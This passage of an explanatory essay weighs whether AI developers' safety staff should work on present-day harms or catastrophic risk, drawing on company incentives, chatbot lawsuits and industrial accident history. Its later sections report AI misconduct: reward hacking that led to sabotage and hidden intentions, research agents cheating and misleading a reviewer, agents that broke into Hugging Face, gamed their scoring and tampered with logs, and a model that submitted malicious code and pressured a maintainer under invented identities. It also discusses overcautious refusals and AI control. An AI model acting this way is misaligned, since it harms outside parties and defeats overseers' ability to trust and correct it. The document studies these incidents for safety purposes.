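Legal liability strengthens the case for this division of labour. Nolan quotes Anthropic's warning to investors that no single insurer, and possibly not the whole industry, could cover the damage from a catastrophic AI incident. A company can't pay out more than it owns, so once damages pass that limit, a worse disaster costs its owners nothing extra. Fear of lawsuits therefore gives a developer a much fuller incentive to fix bad medical advice than to prevent a catastrophe. It makes sense to leave the repairs that courts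 and customers reward to product teams and reserve safety staff for work that nobody would otherwise fund.

### The research companies had reasons to do

In 2024, Delaney and colleagues tried to work out what companies would fund without outside help. They collected 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published between January 2022 and July 2024 on preventing large-scale accidents and misuse. They sorted the papers into nine approaches and listed two more for which they found no papers. Then they asked how much each approach would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation, or make its products more useful.

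| Approach | Papers | Outlook in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback | 31 | No large fall |
| Interpretability (explaining a model's inner workings) | 19 | No large fall |
| Robustness to unusual or hostile inputs | 10 | No large fall |
| Tests for dangerous abilities or behaviour | 9 | No large fall |
| Reducing power-seeking | 3 | Some growth |
| Honesty | 3 | Some growth |
| Safety by design | 2 | Likely neglect |
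| Unlearning dangerous knowledge | 2 | Some growth |
| Model organisms of misalignment | 1 | Likely neglect |
| Safety among many AI systems | 0 | Likely neglect |
| Control of untrusted models | 0 | Some growth |

Companies had commercial reasons to pursue most of the top four approaches, which account for 86% of the papers. Human feedback makes chatbots more useful, and robustness lets companies sell AI for higher-stakes jobs. The commercial case for interpretability is weaker, because few customers notice it. Delaney and colleagues suggest that Anthropic's values and history may do more to explain the interpretability research, since Anthropic wrote most of those papers.

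They expected companies to neglect three areas. Safety by design looks for ways to build AI that would be safer from the outset than AI built with today's methods, but it is long-term research with no foreseeable product. They expected companies to neglect safety among many AI systems because it is hard to assign blame when several companies' systems cause an accident together. Model organisms are small models that researchers deliberately make deceptive or otherwise dangerous to study them, much as biologists use mice. These experiments can alarm the public and encourage regulation. They can also make a company easier to sue for negligence by showing that it knew about a danger.

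The forecast is more than two years old and covered only published papers. It probably undercounted robustness research, which companies may keep private to avoid helping attackers. Part of it also seems out of date. Delaney and colleagues found no company papers on control, which means keeping a model from doing damage even if it is misaligned. By late 2025, Bowman's account of the sabotage report described control as one of the three traditional pillars of a safety argument, alongside limited abilities and good alignment. That account reflects one company's practice and is not a new count of papers. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* made a later count, but mainly to measure work on deployed systems, which Delaney and colleagues had left out.

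Their three incentives still help sort present-day harms. Bad answers to a suicidal teenager damage a company's reputation and may break the law, so a product team has strong reasons to act. A scam victim often doesn't know which chatbot wrote the message, if any did. By the product-team test, work on scams is therefore more likely to go unfunded than work on crisis advice, but benefit to the business can't then be the reason to do it.

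### When the harm is profitable

So far the argument has assumed that harm is bad for business, or at worst makes no difference to it. Some harms attract customers.

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it far too flattering. ChatGPT praised terrible ideas and encouraged users' anger and doubts. Researchers call this tendency to tell users what they want to hear sycophancy. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days. It later said it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. People who tried the new version in tests liked it. Some expert testers felt something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and launched the update anyway.

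Commercial pressure helped cause the problem and helped fix it. Users gave flattering responses high ratings but later mocked them in public. Subtler flattery might have kept the high ratings without attracting mockery. Demand for flattery didn't disappear. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 that August, so many users complained that the company soon brought the old model back for paying customers.

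The craze for using Grok to undress people in photos increased use of the product. X reduced the harm by limiting image generation to subscribers, but this gave people who wanted the images a reason to pay.

For companion chatbots, which play the part of a friend or partner, the conflict between reducing harm and making money is permanent. Suppose an app has a million subscribers who pay $10 a month, and a limit on long late-night conversations would make 5% of them leave. The limit would cost the company $6 million a year. If the company expects the limit to save it $3 million a year in lawsuits, then on commercial grounds alone it should keep the harmful design.

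#### The lawsuits

Whether lawsuits correct this depends on their size and speed. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, formed an intense attachment to one and killed himself. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, also a defendant, agreed to settle her case and several others. By then Character.AI had barred under-18s from open-ended conversations with its chatbots, but that came 21 months after Sewell's death.

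In August 2025 the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had helped him explore ways to kill himself and had offered to draft a suicide note. OpenAI replied that he had been at risk before he used the chatbot and had violated its terms of use. More lawsuits followed. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) counts eight complaints from state attorneys general and five from private plaintiffs in a single week of October 2026. The eight states filed separately but shared lawyers and long passages of text. Many of their accusations resemble those that Meta settled that August over teenagers' use of social media.

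The private cases vary widely. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three suits against OpenAI that week, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* reports another case, in which a mother claims that the chatbot's design led to her daughter's death. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports parents' claim that ChatGPT drew up a schedule for reducing the anti-seizure medicine that was keeping their daughter alive.

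These are allegations, and it is hard to prove that a chatbot caused a particular suicide. The lawsuits still raise the expected cost of careless design, and a company facing eight states at once has more to lose than one facing a single family. But lawsuits are useful in addition to the baseline and are a poor substitute for it, because the cost usually comes after someone has died, and a company may settle before a court rules on what it should have done.

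Business benefit also can't explain why a developer would turn down a profitable customer. In February 2026 President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to allow every lawful use of its models, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War also labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Nolan reports that a district court largely sided with the company in August, that an appeals panel upheld the label in September, and that Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. Anthropic warned investors that the dispute could lead customers to delay or abandon purchases, so a company that considered only revenue would probably have accepted the government's terms.

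### Does safer AI speed up the race?

Some people see the sales that safety work brings as a problem. Nielsen's *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023) calls practical alignment work "extremely accelerationist". He thinks AI would still be a minor news story if ChatGPT had behaved like Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users got to post racist messages in 2016. Alignment made ChatGPT polite enough for customers, investors and governments, and its success set off a race to build more powerful systems.

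Nielsen (2025) developed the argument in a later talk, *ASI existential risk*. He calls alignment "a form of market-supplied safety", because companies will pay for it as long as it improves their products. He thinks superintelligent AI might escape human control, but that the deepest danger is the power it would give to whoever used it, for instance to design a virus. Alignment doesn't remove this danger, since armies and criminals can retrain a well-behaved model or build their own. Nobody has a commercial reason to supply other kinds of safety, such as stronger institutions and defences against dangerous technologies.

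Critics accused Nielsen of opposing alignment altogether. He responded by comparing the situation to a swimmer with weak arms. Strengthening them will help her, but she will eventually swim worse if she trains nothing else. He believes that many people working on alignment at OpenAI and Anthropic have made human extinction, or something similarly bad, more likely, though he says he hopes he is wrong.

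If Nielsen is right, the commercial value of present-day work is a reason against doing it, because profitable work brings more money into AI. A scam filter that banks would pay for is one example.

The usual reply is that companies would sell unsafe products anyway. Millions of people have used Grok despite its weak safeguards, and Nielsen himself notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model with few or no apparent protections against biological misuse. Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, argued in 2023 that cruder methods would have fixed many of the same problems. He also thought that if RLHF had been held back, people might have underestimated AI for longer, and the change might have been more sudden once they realised their mistake.

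This reply is hard to combine with the business argument. If unsafe products sell just as well, safety doesn't win customers, and the argument that it brings revenue, and therefore influence, fails. Both claims can be true only if safety mostly affects *which* company people buy from and has little effect on how much AI they buy in total.

Work on many present-day harms plausibly wins customers from rivals without growing the industry much. Suppose a scam filter brings a careful developer $100 million a year, of which $95 million comes from rivals' customers and $5 million from people who would otherwise not have bought AI. The industry barely grows, and the careful developer gains on the others. RLHF was different because it helped create a new mass market. A method that made agents reliable enough to run a firm's payments unsupervised could do the same, and Nielsen's objection has much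 more force in that case.

Nielsen would probably not be satisfied with customers moving to a more careful company. He judges safety work by whether it makes AI companies more central and powerful or builds capacity elsewhere in society. By that standard, the developer would do better to give its scam filter away to banks and rivals than to sell it, even though it would lose most of the revenue that justified the project.

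## Present-day work that spreads a culture of safety

A developer that gives away its scam filter loses revenue but may help spread a culture of safety, which the restrictive rule accepts as a reason for the work. Rivals who receive the filter might start to treat scams as their own responsibility, and the engineers who built it might become quicker to report other problems. Managers can easily abuse this justification, because they can claim that almost any project builds good habits.

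Safety culture could spread in three ways. Staff may form habits such as reporting faults and delaying a launch when something looks wrong. Managers may get practice choosing between safety and money before the stakes are high. Rivals may copy good practices they can see.

### Practising hard decisions

Karnofsky wants AI companies to practise making hard decisions because they already face some. *What AI companies can do today to help* gives examples, including whether to launch a product that adds to the hype and which outside safety researchers should get access to a model. He suggests advisory boards or internal task forces to weigh how such choices affect the world as well as profits. He also wants companies to discuss harder cases in advance, such as when to stop training more powerful models and when to approach the government.

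Work on present-day harms can provide some of this practice. A company that would lose $6 million a year by limiting late-night conversations on its companion app faces a small version of the choice over a dangerous model. In both cases, the lost sales are certain, people dispute the harm, and rivals will carry on regardless. Managers who have given up $6 million for safety may find it easier to give up $600 million, though that is a guess. But if managers overrule the safety staff every time, the staff may learn to stop objecting.

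Karnofsky also recommended that companies announce in advance how they would handle such cases. He thought these commitments should generally be non-binding, because nobody can predict the future in enough detail, but that they would still make the right choice more likely. In February 2026, Anthropic gave up its hard commitment to pause. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that Karnofsky, who had joined the company after it made the commitment, argued for the change. His position is consistent with what he wrote in 2023, but the episode shows how easily a company can drop a commitment once keeping it looks likely to require a large sacrifice.

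### What rivals copy

Bowman sees Anthropic's safety policy partly as a way to show that a company can stay near the frontier while being demonstrably safe. If Anthropic does this, its rivals can no longer say that this level of safety is impossible or commercially impractical.

A rival might copy the words of a policy and ignore its purpose, so Bowman proposes the LeCun Test, named after Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who dismisses the extinction risk. If another leading developer adopts a well-written policy as binding, that developer should still behave safely even when the person in charge of the policy thinks the concerns are mostly nonsense. If it doesn't, the failure should at least be visible to everyone, and somebody should have to answer for it. Bowman compares this to cybersecurity standards, which give a firm some protection even if its managers doubt that anyone will attack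 it.

The test works for present-day harms too. A sceptic could sign a promise to "take users' wellbeing seriously" without changing anything. He would have much less room to do that under a rule that no model goes on sale until an outside tester publishes results showing that it detects 95% of clear crisis disclosures. But Bowman warns that a policy that is too detailed too early can commit a company to needless busywork, and that one that is too strict can trigger an unwarranted pause and damage the company's credibility.

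Copying has the best evidence of the three mechanisms. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, company safety frameworks have served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. Once a practice is law, even sceptical developers have to follow it. But those frameworks concern catastrophic risks, so their spread is a reason to publish good policies on catastrophe and little evidence that present-day work such as scam filters would spread too. A developer that wants its present-day work to spread the same way would have to publish the standard, the test and the results, and most product fixes come with none of these.

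Anthropic's own policy does less well on Bowman's test without the commitment to pause. The July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* has sections on industry-wide recommendations, risk reports and external review. A sceptic in charge of it could continue where the original version would have required a pause, although outside reviewers might make the sceptic's failures easier to see.

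### The Texas City explosion

Habits are harder to observe than published policies. The claim is that people who are careful about small harms will also be careful about enormous ones. Heavy industry has tested this claim for decades, often unintentionally.

On 23 March 2005, contract workers at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, returned to their trailers from a lunch celebrating an excellent record on personal injuries (Insurance Journal, 2012). Nearby, operators restarting a processing unit had overfilled a tower. The liquid was 158 feet deep at one point, while the control system showed about 8 feet. Shortly after the lunch, an explosion killed 15 people and injured 180.

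BP then set up an independent panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state, to examine safety at its five American refineries. The report of the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually called the Baker Panel report, distinguishes personal safety from process safety. Personal safety concerns slips, falls and vehicle accidents, which mostly hurt one worker at a time. Process safety concerns leaks, fires and explosions, which can kill many people at once. The panel found that BP "mistakenly interpreted improving personal injury rates" as a sign that its processes were acceptably safe.

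The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, which investigated the accident itself, describes how that happened. In July 2004 the refinery's managers reported a "best ever" injury rate to a visiting executive. But leaks and similar releases had risen from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. BP's leaders considered intervening further at Texas City but didn't, one of them said, because injury rates had improved. Two months before the explosion, consultants who had surveyed 1,080 employees told the managers that workers thought management was "too worried about seat belts" and not worried enough about a catastrophe. The managers had an incentive to focus on injuries, because a bad injury rate counted against them immediately, while a corroded pipe might not fail until someone else was in charge.

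The same kind of celebration took place five years later on the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig that BP was leasing. Company officials had flown out partly to praise the crew for having no injuries that led to missed work, and the rig exploded that day.

The two disasters show that a company can prevent small accidents and still fail to prevent large ones. They can't show how common this is, because there are no inquiries into refineries with few injuries and no explosion.

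### The accident pyramid

The belief that small accidents predict large ones goes back to Herbert Heinrich, an American who studied about 1,500 organisations. According to The Open University's *Assessing risk in engineering, work and life*, he concluded in 1931 that for every major injury there are 29 minor ones and 300 accidents that injure nobody. The numbers form a pyramid when drawn as a diagram, and many safety managers took it to mean that preventing the accidents at the base would also prevent the major injuries at the top.

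Heinrich's ratio of minor to serious accidents doesn't imply that preventing the minor ones will also prevent the serious ones. If workers slip on wet floors and explosions come from corroded pipes, drying the floors will prevent slips but leave explosions as likely as before. The numbers are also doubtful. Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation* reports Fred Manuele's objections that Heinrich changed the ratio in later editions without explanation and that Heinrich's original files no longer exist.

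Better data came from American chemical plants. Elliott, Kleindorfer and colleagues (2007), in *Linking OII and RMP\*Info Data*, matched injury records with reports of major accidents at 1,086 facilities between 1996 and 2000. Plants looked safer day to day if they had had an accident involving a death, an evacuation, environmental damage or at least $100,000 of property damage. They had 2.62 injuries and illnesses a year per 100 workers, compared with 3.46 at the other plants.

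Most of that reversal comes from the kind of plant. Poultry processors injure many workers but hold fewer dangerous chemicals than petrochemical plants. When Elliott and colleagues adjusted for the chemicals on site, they found no statistically significant link in either direction. Only 53 plants had an accident of the serious kind, so the study could have missed a modest link. (One of its authors, Isadore Rosenthal, also sat on the Baker Panel, so the two aren't fully independent.)

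Airlines show no sign of the pyramid either. Arnold Barnett and Alexander Wang compared major US airlines from 1990 to early 1996 in the Flight Safety Foundation's *Passenger-mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety* (2000). Airlines with more non-fatal accidents and incidents had a slightly lower risk of killing a passenger. The correlation was −0.10 for incidents and −0.34 for serious accidents. With so few airlines and fatal crashes, these negative correlations could easily be chance, but a strong pyramid should have produced positive ones.

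The best evidence in favour comes from mining. In *Heinrich Revisited*, Moore, Yorio and colleagues (2020) used records from 27,466 American mines between 2000 and 2012 to test whether less serious events in one year predicted a death at the same mine the next year. They ran the analysis with and without an adjustment for hours worked, because bigger mines have more events of every kind. The table shows how much each additional event multiplied the risk of a fatal accident.

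| One more event in the previous year | Unadjusted | Adjusted for hours worked |
|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | 6.63 | 1.37 |
| Injury that cost working days | 1.10 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Other reportable injury | 1.19 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Near miss | 1.08 | 1.02 |

After the adjustment, ordinary injuries barely predicted deaths, but near misses and disabling injuries still did, likely because they share causes with fatal accidents. Nearly three-quarters of the near misses were roof falls, which can kill. Machinery and powered vehicles accounted for 48% of deaths and 39% of disabling injuries, but only about 21% of ordinary injuries.

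Moore and colleagues also found some support for the pyramid. Even after the adjustment, mines that lost more than 100 working days to injuries in a year were 2.69 times as likely to have a fatal accident the next year as mines that lost none. Everyday injuries therefore give some warning of fatal accidents. But 87% of the fatal accidents killed one person, so the study mostly links small accidents to slightly larger ones, not to a different kind of event such as a refinery explosion.

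### Which routines carry over to AI

This evidence gives little reason to expect that a company whose chatbot gives few offensive answers could contain a dangerous model. Like slips and falls in industry, offensive answers are frequent, easy to count and mostly unrelated to the causes of a catastrophe. Some routines for handling them could still help with a dangerous model, if staff would use the same routines in both cases. The ratings in this table are judgements by analogy with industry, since nobody has measured any of this at AI companies.

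| Present-day work | What staff practise | Value in preventing a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Investigating an agent that got round a limit but did no damage | Learning from near misses | High |
| Holding back a release because expert testers feel uneasy | Acting before there is proof | High |
| Suspending a harmful feature within hours | Using emergency authority | High, if the system can still be stopped |
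| Fixing bad answers after users complain | Repairing damage afterwards | Low |
| Making answers more polite | Nothing specific | Close to none |

Near misses need deliberate attention because people tend to ignore the ones that look harmless. Peter Madsen and two colleagues studied this among American airlines in *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses* (2016). Airlines improved after their own and other airlines' accidents, but they learned from near misses only where there were obvious signs of major risk, according to The Daily Universe's *BYU study shows inspecting airline near misses could improve safety* (2016). People could easily mistake a near miss for a success when an AI agent borrows an administrator's password and finishes the job without losing any data.

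Expert testing before launch is a useful routine, but it failed in 2025 when OpenAI launched an overly flattering GPT-4o update despite some testers' unease. A model that was hiding dangerous behaviour might also get good scores before launch and make only a few experts uneasy.

Some present-day work may teach the wrong habit. A product team that gets very good at patching problems after launch learns that launching early is safe because it can fix things later. That is true for most products, but a company needs the opposite habit when a single failure could be irreversible.

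So whether present-day work spreads a culture of safety depends more on how people do a project than on which harm they choose. Suppose the engineer with the scam project only retrains a filter until it misses half as many scams. The victims benefit, but her colleagues have practised nothing they would need in a catastrophe. If her team also traces each large missed fraud to the point where monitoring failed, and tells the people who watch for weapons research what it found, it has practised something useful. The culture argument can justify only those extra steps, which might take a few weeks of the six months.

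A sceptic could reply that a developer should practise on extreme risks directly, through drills or by studying cases such as the break-in at Hugging Face. That practice would be more relevant, but drills don't put managers under the commercial pressure of losing customers, and real product incidents do so far more often than serious containment failures. It seems sensible to practise on the incidents that occur anyway, without taking on new present-day projects just for practice.

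### When safety work creates a backlash

Visible safety work can also spread hostility to safety. In December 2022, two weeks after the launch of ChatGPT, Paul Christiano warned that companies were using alignment techniques to make models extremely conservative and inoffensive. If companies presented such models as alignment's great successes, people who found them annoying might turn against alignment itself. Christiano put the risk of an irreversible AI catastrophe at around 10% to 20%, and he didn't want a quarrel over chatbots' manners to undermine the effort to prevent it. He saw alignment as a purely technical problem. Whether a model should write sexual content or discuss politics was a separate decision, which different companies could make differently. (Casper shared the worry about a backlash, though not the separation.)

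Several readers thought a backlash against safety filters had already begun. One pointed to Stable Diffusion 2.0, an image generator whose makers had removed sexual images from its training data. The filter apparently also removed many ordinary pictures of people, so the model got worse at drawing people, and some users decided to train their own models. The reader knew of someone who had bought a machine with four expensive AI chips for this reason. If that reaction is common, over-filtering leads to more models controlled by people who want no safeguards at all.

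Another reader doubted there would be much backlash if customers could choose among many AI systems. The reader thought a backlash was likely only if a few large companies made all the good systems and all were too cautious, in which case people would be right to worry about the companies' power. Christiano answered that people get politically worked up about things that hardly affect them. He also thought people who disliked how AI empowered their opponents should oppose AI development itself rather than hope for AI that nobody can control. A third suggestion was that ChatGPT should state prominently that it reflected the preferences of OpenAI's chosen raters, so that users would be angry with OpenAI rather than with the idea of steering a model. One commenter showed the confusion Christiano feared by complaining that alignment had turned into "forcing AI to express the correct politics."

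Later events have partly borne him out. In February 2024 Google suspended its Gemini model's ability to generate pictures of people after it drew racially diverse soldiers in Nazi-era uniforms, and the episode became a standard example of "woke AI". In July 2025 President Trump signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which required agencies to buy only language models that met standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality. By February 2026 the label had spread to issues unrelated to making chatbots inoffensive, and Trump called Anthropic a "woke company" during their dispute over mass surveillance and autonomous weapons.

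But the critics haven't rejected alignment in Christiano's sense. An order for neutral models requires developers to steer them more precisely, but towards different values. The greater danger so far has been overcorrection. In July 2025 xAI told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, and within days the chatbot was praising Hitler.

The backlash also depends on which harm a developer addresses. Congress passed the Take It Down Act, which covers fake sexual images, almost unanimously in the same year that the White House was attacking "woke AI". People of all parties can see who is hurt by a fake sexual image, but they are much less likely to agree on who benefits when a chatbot refuses to tell a joke. A developer that wants its present-day work to win support for safety should therefore concentrate on harms with identifiable victims, and also count needless refusals as failures.

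### Telling culture from display

A manager who approves a project because it should spread a culture of safety needs a way to check whether it is changing behaviour. The clearest sign is a decision by the company to give something up for safety. If a product would earn $10 million a week and managers hold it back for three weeks because testers are uneasy, their caution costs the company $30 million. OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to shelve a model that had fallen short in alignment tests may be an example. A delay proves little if the product wasn't ready anyway, so Karnofsky's question about commercial motives is useful here too. He adds that even safety measures taken for good publicity show that enough people care about safety to make the publicity worth having.

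The records from Texas City suggest easier signs for a manager to check every month, such as whether the company finishes the repairs it has promised. The refinery completed 95% of its process-safety tasks on time in 2002 and 79% in 2004, and its process-safety manager said the rate had fallen since the company stopped counting it towards bonuses. Completed paperwork is a poor sign, because staff there had ticked off critical start-up steps without doing them.

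Another sign is how an organization treats people who report problems. The refinery's business plan, dated eight days before the explosion, included a warning that the site was "not reporting all incidents in fear of consequences." In the five years before the accident, the liquid in the tower rose above the gauge's range in more than three-quarters of start-ups, and the operators didn't report it. When an AI developer starts to take near misses seriously, the number of reports should therefore go up at first. If a manager rewards teams for a low count, they will probably report fewer near misses, whether or not the systems are any safer.

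## Present-day work that advances long-term safety

Engineers also learn what to fix from reports of near misses, and some of those fixes may still work on the far more capable models that safety-focused developers worry about. How much present-day work the restrictive rule allows for the sake of long-run safety depends mostly on how well fixes carry over to those models.

A mitigation that keeps 90% of its effect with each new generation of models would have 59% left after five generations. One that keeps only 50% each time would have about 3% left. Nobody knows these rates in advance, so a developer has to judge whether a mitigation will last from how it works. A list of banned phrases stops working once a model can put the same idea another way. A method for finding the training examples that taught a model to lie is more likely to last.

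Staff can also use what they learned from a mitigation even after it stops working. A team that has traced one bad behaviour to a faulty training reward will know to check the rewards next time.

### Why today's fixes might carry over

Unlike an AI takeover, an agent altering a record or hiding a code change is a failure engineers can study. In 2026 Anthropic published case studies of failures like these to find "concrete anchor points" for otherwise abstract threats. Researchers can use such examples to measure how often similar failures happen and to build safeguards against them.

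Real use also turns up problems that tests miss. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that the model's most concerning behaviour appeared only after Anthropic staff had begun using it under monitoring. Anthropic had added a 24-hour alignment review before wider internal use, but that was too short to test agents that work for long periods across a network. Real users also give quick feedback on a safeguard, because some will try to get round it and others will complain that it blocks ordinary requests.

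The best reason to expect present-day work to improve long-term safety is that some everyday failures may have the same cause as the more dangerous ones people fear. One example is reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in training without doing what its developers wanted, for instance by making a broken program pass its tests without fixing it. In November 2025 Anthropic published a study of an experimental model that learned to do this on real coding tasks. According to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*, the model also began hiding its intentions, cooperating with malicious actors and sabotaging safety tools, although nobody had trained or told it to. If cheating on coding tasks can lead to sabotage, engineers who prevent the cheating may prevent both. But this was one experimental model, so the study shows that a shared cause is possible without showing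 that it is common.

### Casper's three arguments

Casper made a broader case in 2022, replying to Christiano's warning about a backlash against alignment. He counted almost any difficult problem involving AI and society as a near-term application, including self-driving cars, search engines, weapons, unemployment and misused image generators. He gave three arguments for working on these problems.

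Casper's moral argument is that harms short of extinction matter in their own right, just as health, poverty and animal welfare do. Anyone who accepts this has a reason to work on present harms, whether or not that work also advances long-term safety. The argument is not evidence that it does, and Casper tied only his other two arguments to existential risk.

Work on present-day problems may also teach lessons that help with long-term safety. Casper found it "incredibly hard to imagine" people making today's applications go well without developing tools and policies that they could reuse when the stakes are higher. Self-driving cars would have to be reliable in unfamiliar conditions and able to detect abnormal situations. Designers of recommender systems, which choose what people see on video and social media sites, would have to distinguish what people truly want from what they seem to want.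 Governments would need national and international laws on AI weapons, legal definitions of the harm done by biased systems and fake images, and ways for victims to seek redress. Casper thought the laws might matter most, because a bureaucracy that grew up around ordinary harms could later slow or block the release of dangerous systems.

Researchers would learn much more about long-term safety from some of the engineering examples than from others. Recommender systems are close to the long-run problem. A system that learns from clicks can promote what holds people's attention instead of what they value, and a much more capable system could make the same mistake with more power. Self-driving cars are less similar, because a car that hits a cyclist has usually failed to recognise her, whereas the fear about advanced AI is that it would understand the danger and act anyway. General methods for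 spotting abnormal behaviour might help with both, but a researcher who works on cars for that reason will also spend months on problems specific to cars, such as rain on a camera lens.

The European Union's AI Act partly fits what Casper expected, because it now covers both fake intimate images and the most capable models. However, the ban on systems that make such images came after the rules for those models, so the ban can't have helped bring those rules about.

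Casper's remaining argument was that people who worked on extreme risk had made needless opponents by dismissing present harms, which he thought caused much more backlash than the inoffensive chatbots Christiano had in mind. Several sympathetic outsiders had told him that they felt dismissed and were hesitant to get involved. One reader answered that the people who most need persuading are the engineers building AI, many of whom see near-term safety advocates as "annoying scolds and culture warriors". If so, people who work on extreme risk could lose as many allies as they gained by siding with those advocates. Casper and the reader both relied on personal impressions. A developer could also win over most of those who work on present harms by sharing data and taking their research seriously, without moving its own engineers to their problems.

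The argument from lessons is therefore the one that matters for the restrictive rule. Casper gives good reasons to think that solving present problems would produce something useful for later, but he doesn't show that it would produce more than the same people could by working directly on extreme risk.

### Ten failures and a team of AI researchers

Casper's examples were hypothetical. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested transfer experimentally, at least between small models and somewhat larger ones. They had AI agents act as alignment researchers and try to reduce ten failures that existing tests can measure. These included deception, sycophancy, reward hacking, social bias, privacy violations and giving in to disguised requests for harmful help.

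Five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. An agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, spent about half an hour training a small open model on a single chip, and got a score. It then shared the result so the other four could build on it. The agents weren't allowed to copy answers from a stronger model or train on the test questions. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that made the model significantly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

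They scored each method by how much of the distance to a perfect result it covered:

share of gap closed = (score after − score before) / (perfect score − score before).

A model that improves from 40% to 85% on a test has closed 75% of the gap to 100%. Each failure had three to five tests, and Chen and colleagues combined the results with a geometric mean, so a method scored zero overall if it left even one test unimproved.

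The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure, according to Anthropic, which employs two of the researchers. For all ten failures, the top method also improved the model's results on a test the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 human safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each and covered seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favored the agents because the humans couldn't revise their ideas after submitting them, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, some of which will have been lucky.

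#### How far the fixes carried

The selected methods still worked on models between 1.8 and 4.7 times as large as the ones the agents had practised on. This is evidence that the methods transfer to larger models, but only over a small range of sizes. Most of the practice models had between 2 and 4 billion parameters. A model 4.7 times the size of a 2-billion-parameter one has 9.4 billion, and a trillion-parameter model is more than 100 times larger than that. Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether the improvements last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which is how developers often make models more capable.

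The agents reduced all ten failures at once in two larger models, with 32 billion and 72 billion parameters. In those runs, they searched for new fixes on the larger models. So the search method carried over, but a developer would have to repeat the search for each new model.

In a final experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to repair an early version of a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, that hadn't yet had most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours it closed 65% of the gap, using some 2,400 training examples. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full training, reached 72%. The comparison favours Sonnet 5, which was optimising for the audit that produced the scores, while Anthropic's training had many other aims. The two models were also close in ability, at 156 and 158 on an index of general capability, so the experiment was a very mild version of the developer's long-run problem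 of aligning a system far more capable than its supervisor.

When the agents worked against only one test, their methods didn't generalise. This may be the most useful result for anyone who repairs products. A team that adjusts a chatbot until one embarrassing behaviour stops is in the same position and will probably have fixed little else.

An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, so five of them working for 48 hours cost at most $960, plus the chips. If agents can fix well-measured failures this cheaply, human researchers will contribute more by finding failures that nobody can yet measure. Chen and colleagues expect some failures to have no test because they are new, or because they were too minor in weaker models for anyone to write one. A company with millions of users is well placed to notice these failures.

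The agents also needed monitoring. Chen and colleagues caught them cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Usually an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance, but a few tried to mislead the reviewer that approved their plans.

### Agents that worked around limits

A small model that answers test questions is very different from the systems people fear, but some incidents in 2026 were closer to what they fear. In each one, agents got around a limit instead of stopping, and this affected real people or organisations.

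#### The break-in at Hugging Face

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, three researchers from the AI safety groups METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a hack lasting several days, which the agents coordinated on an unauthorised message board. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other used the board, and about 700 joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the evaluation scored them. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes that the agents also worked on getting the scoring system to accept cheats and tried to tamper with logs.

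This was large-scale reward hacking that incidentally harmed another company's systems. The Decoder reports that METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. METR wants to know whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, and whether the developer's planned countermeasures would reliably address the cause. A full investigation could take months.

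#### Mythos 5 and the open-source project

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also had an incident that month. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge, in which seven models had open internet access and the developers' usual cyber safeguards were off. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them. Those 17 came from nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

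In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and used invented identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. Nobody had told the model to deceive anyone. AISI thinks it did so because it kept looking for ways to finish a hard task. AISI had sometimes set up the task wrongly, so that it appeared impossible, but the model behaved similarly in some runs with a correct set-up.

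AISI ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. It now requires a specific justification for internet access and is adding monitoring that can block an action as it happens. It also admits that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people being vigilant.

#### The false police tip

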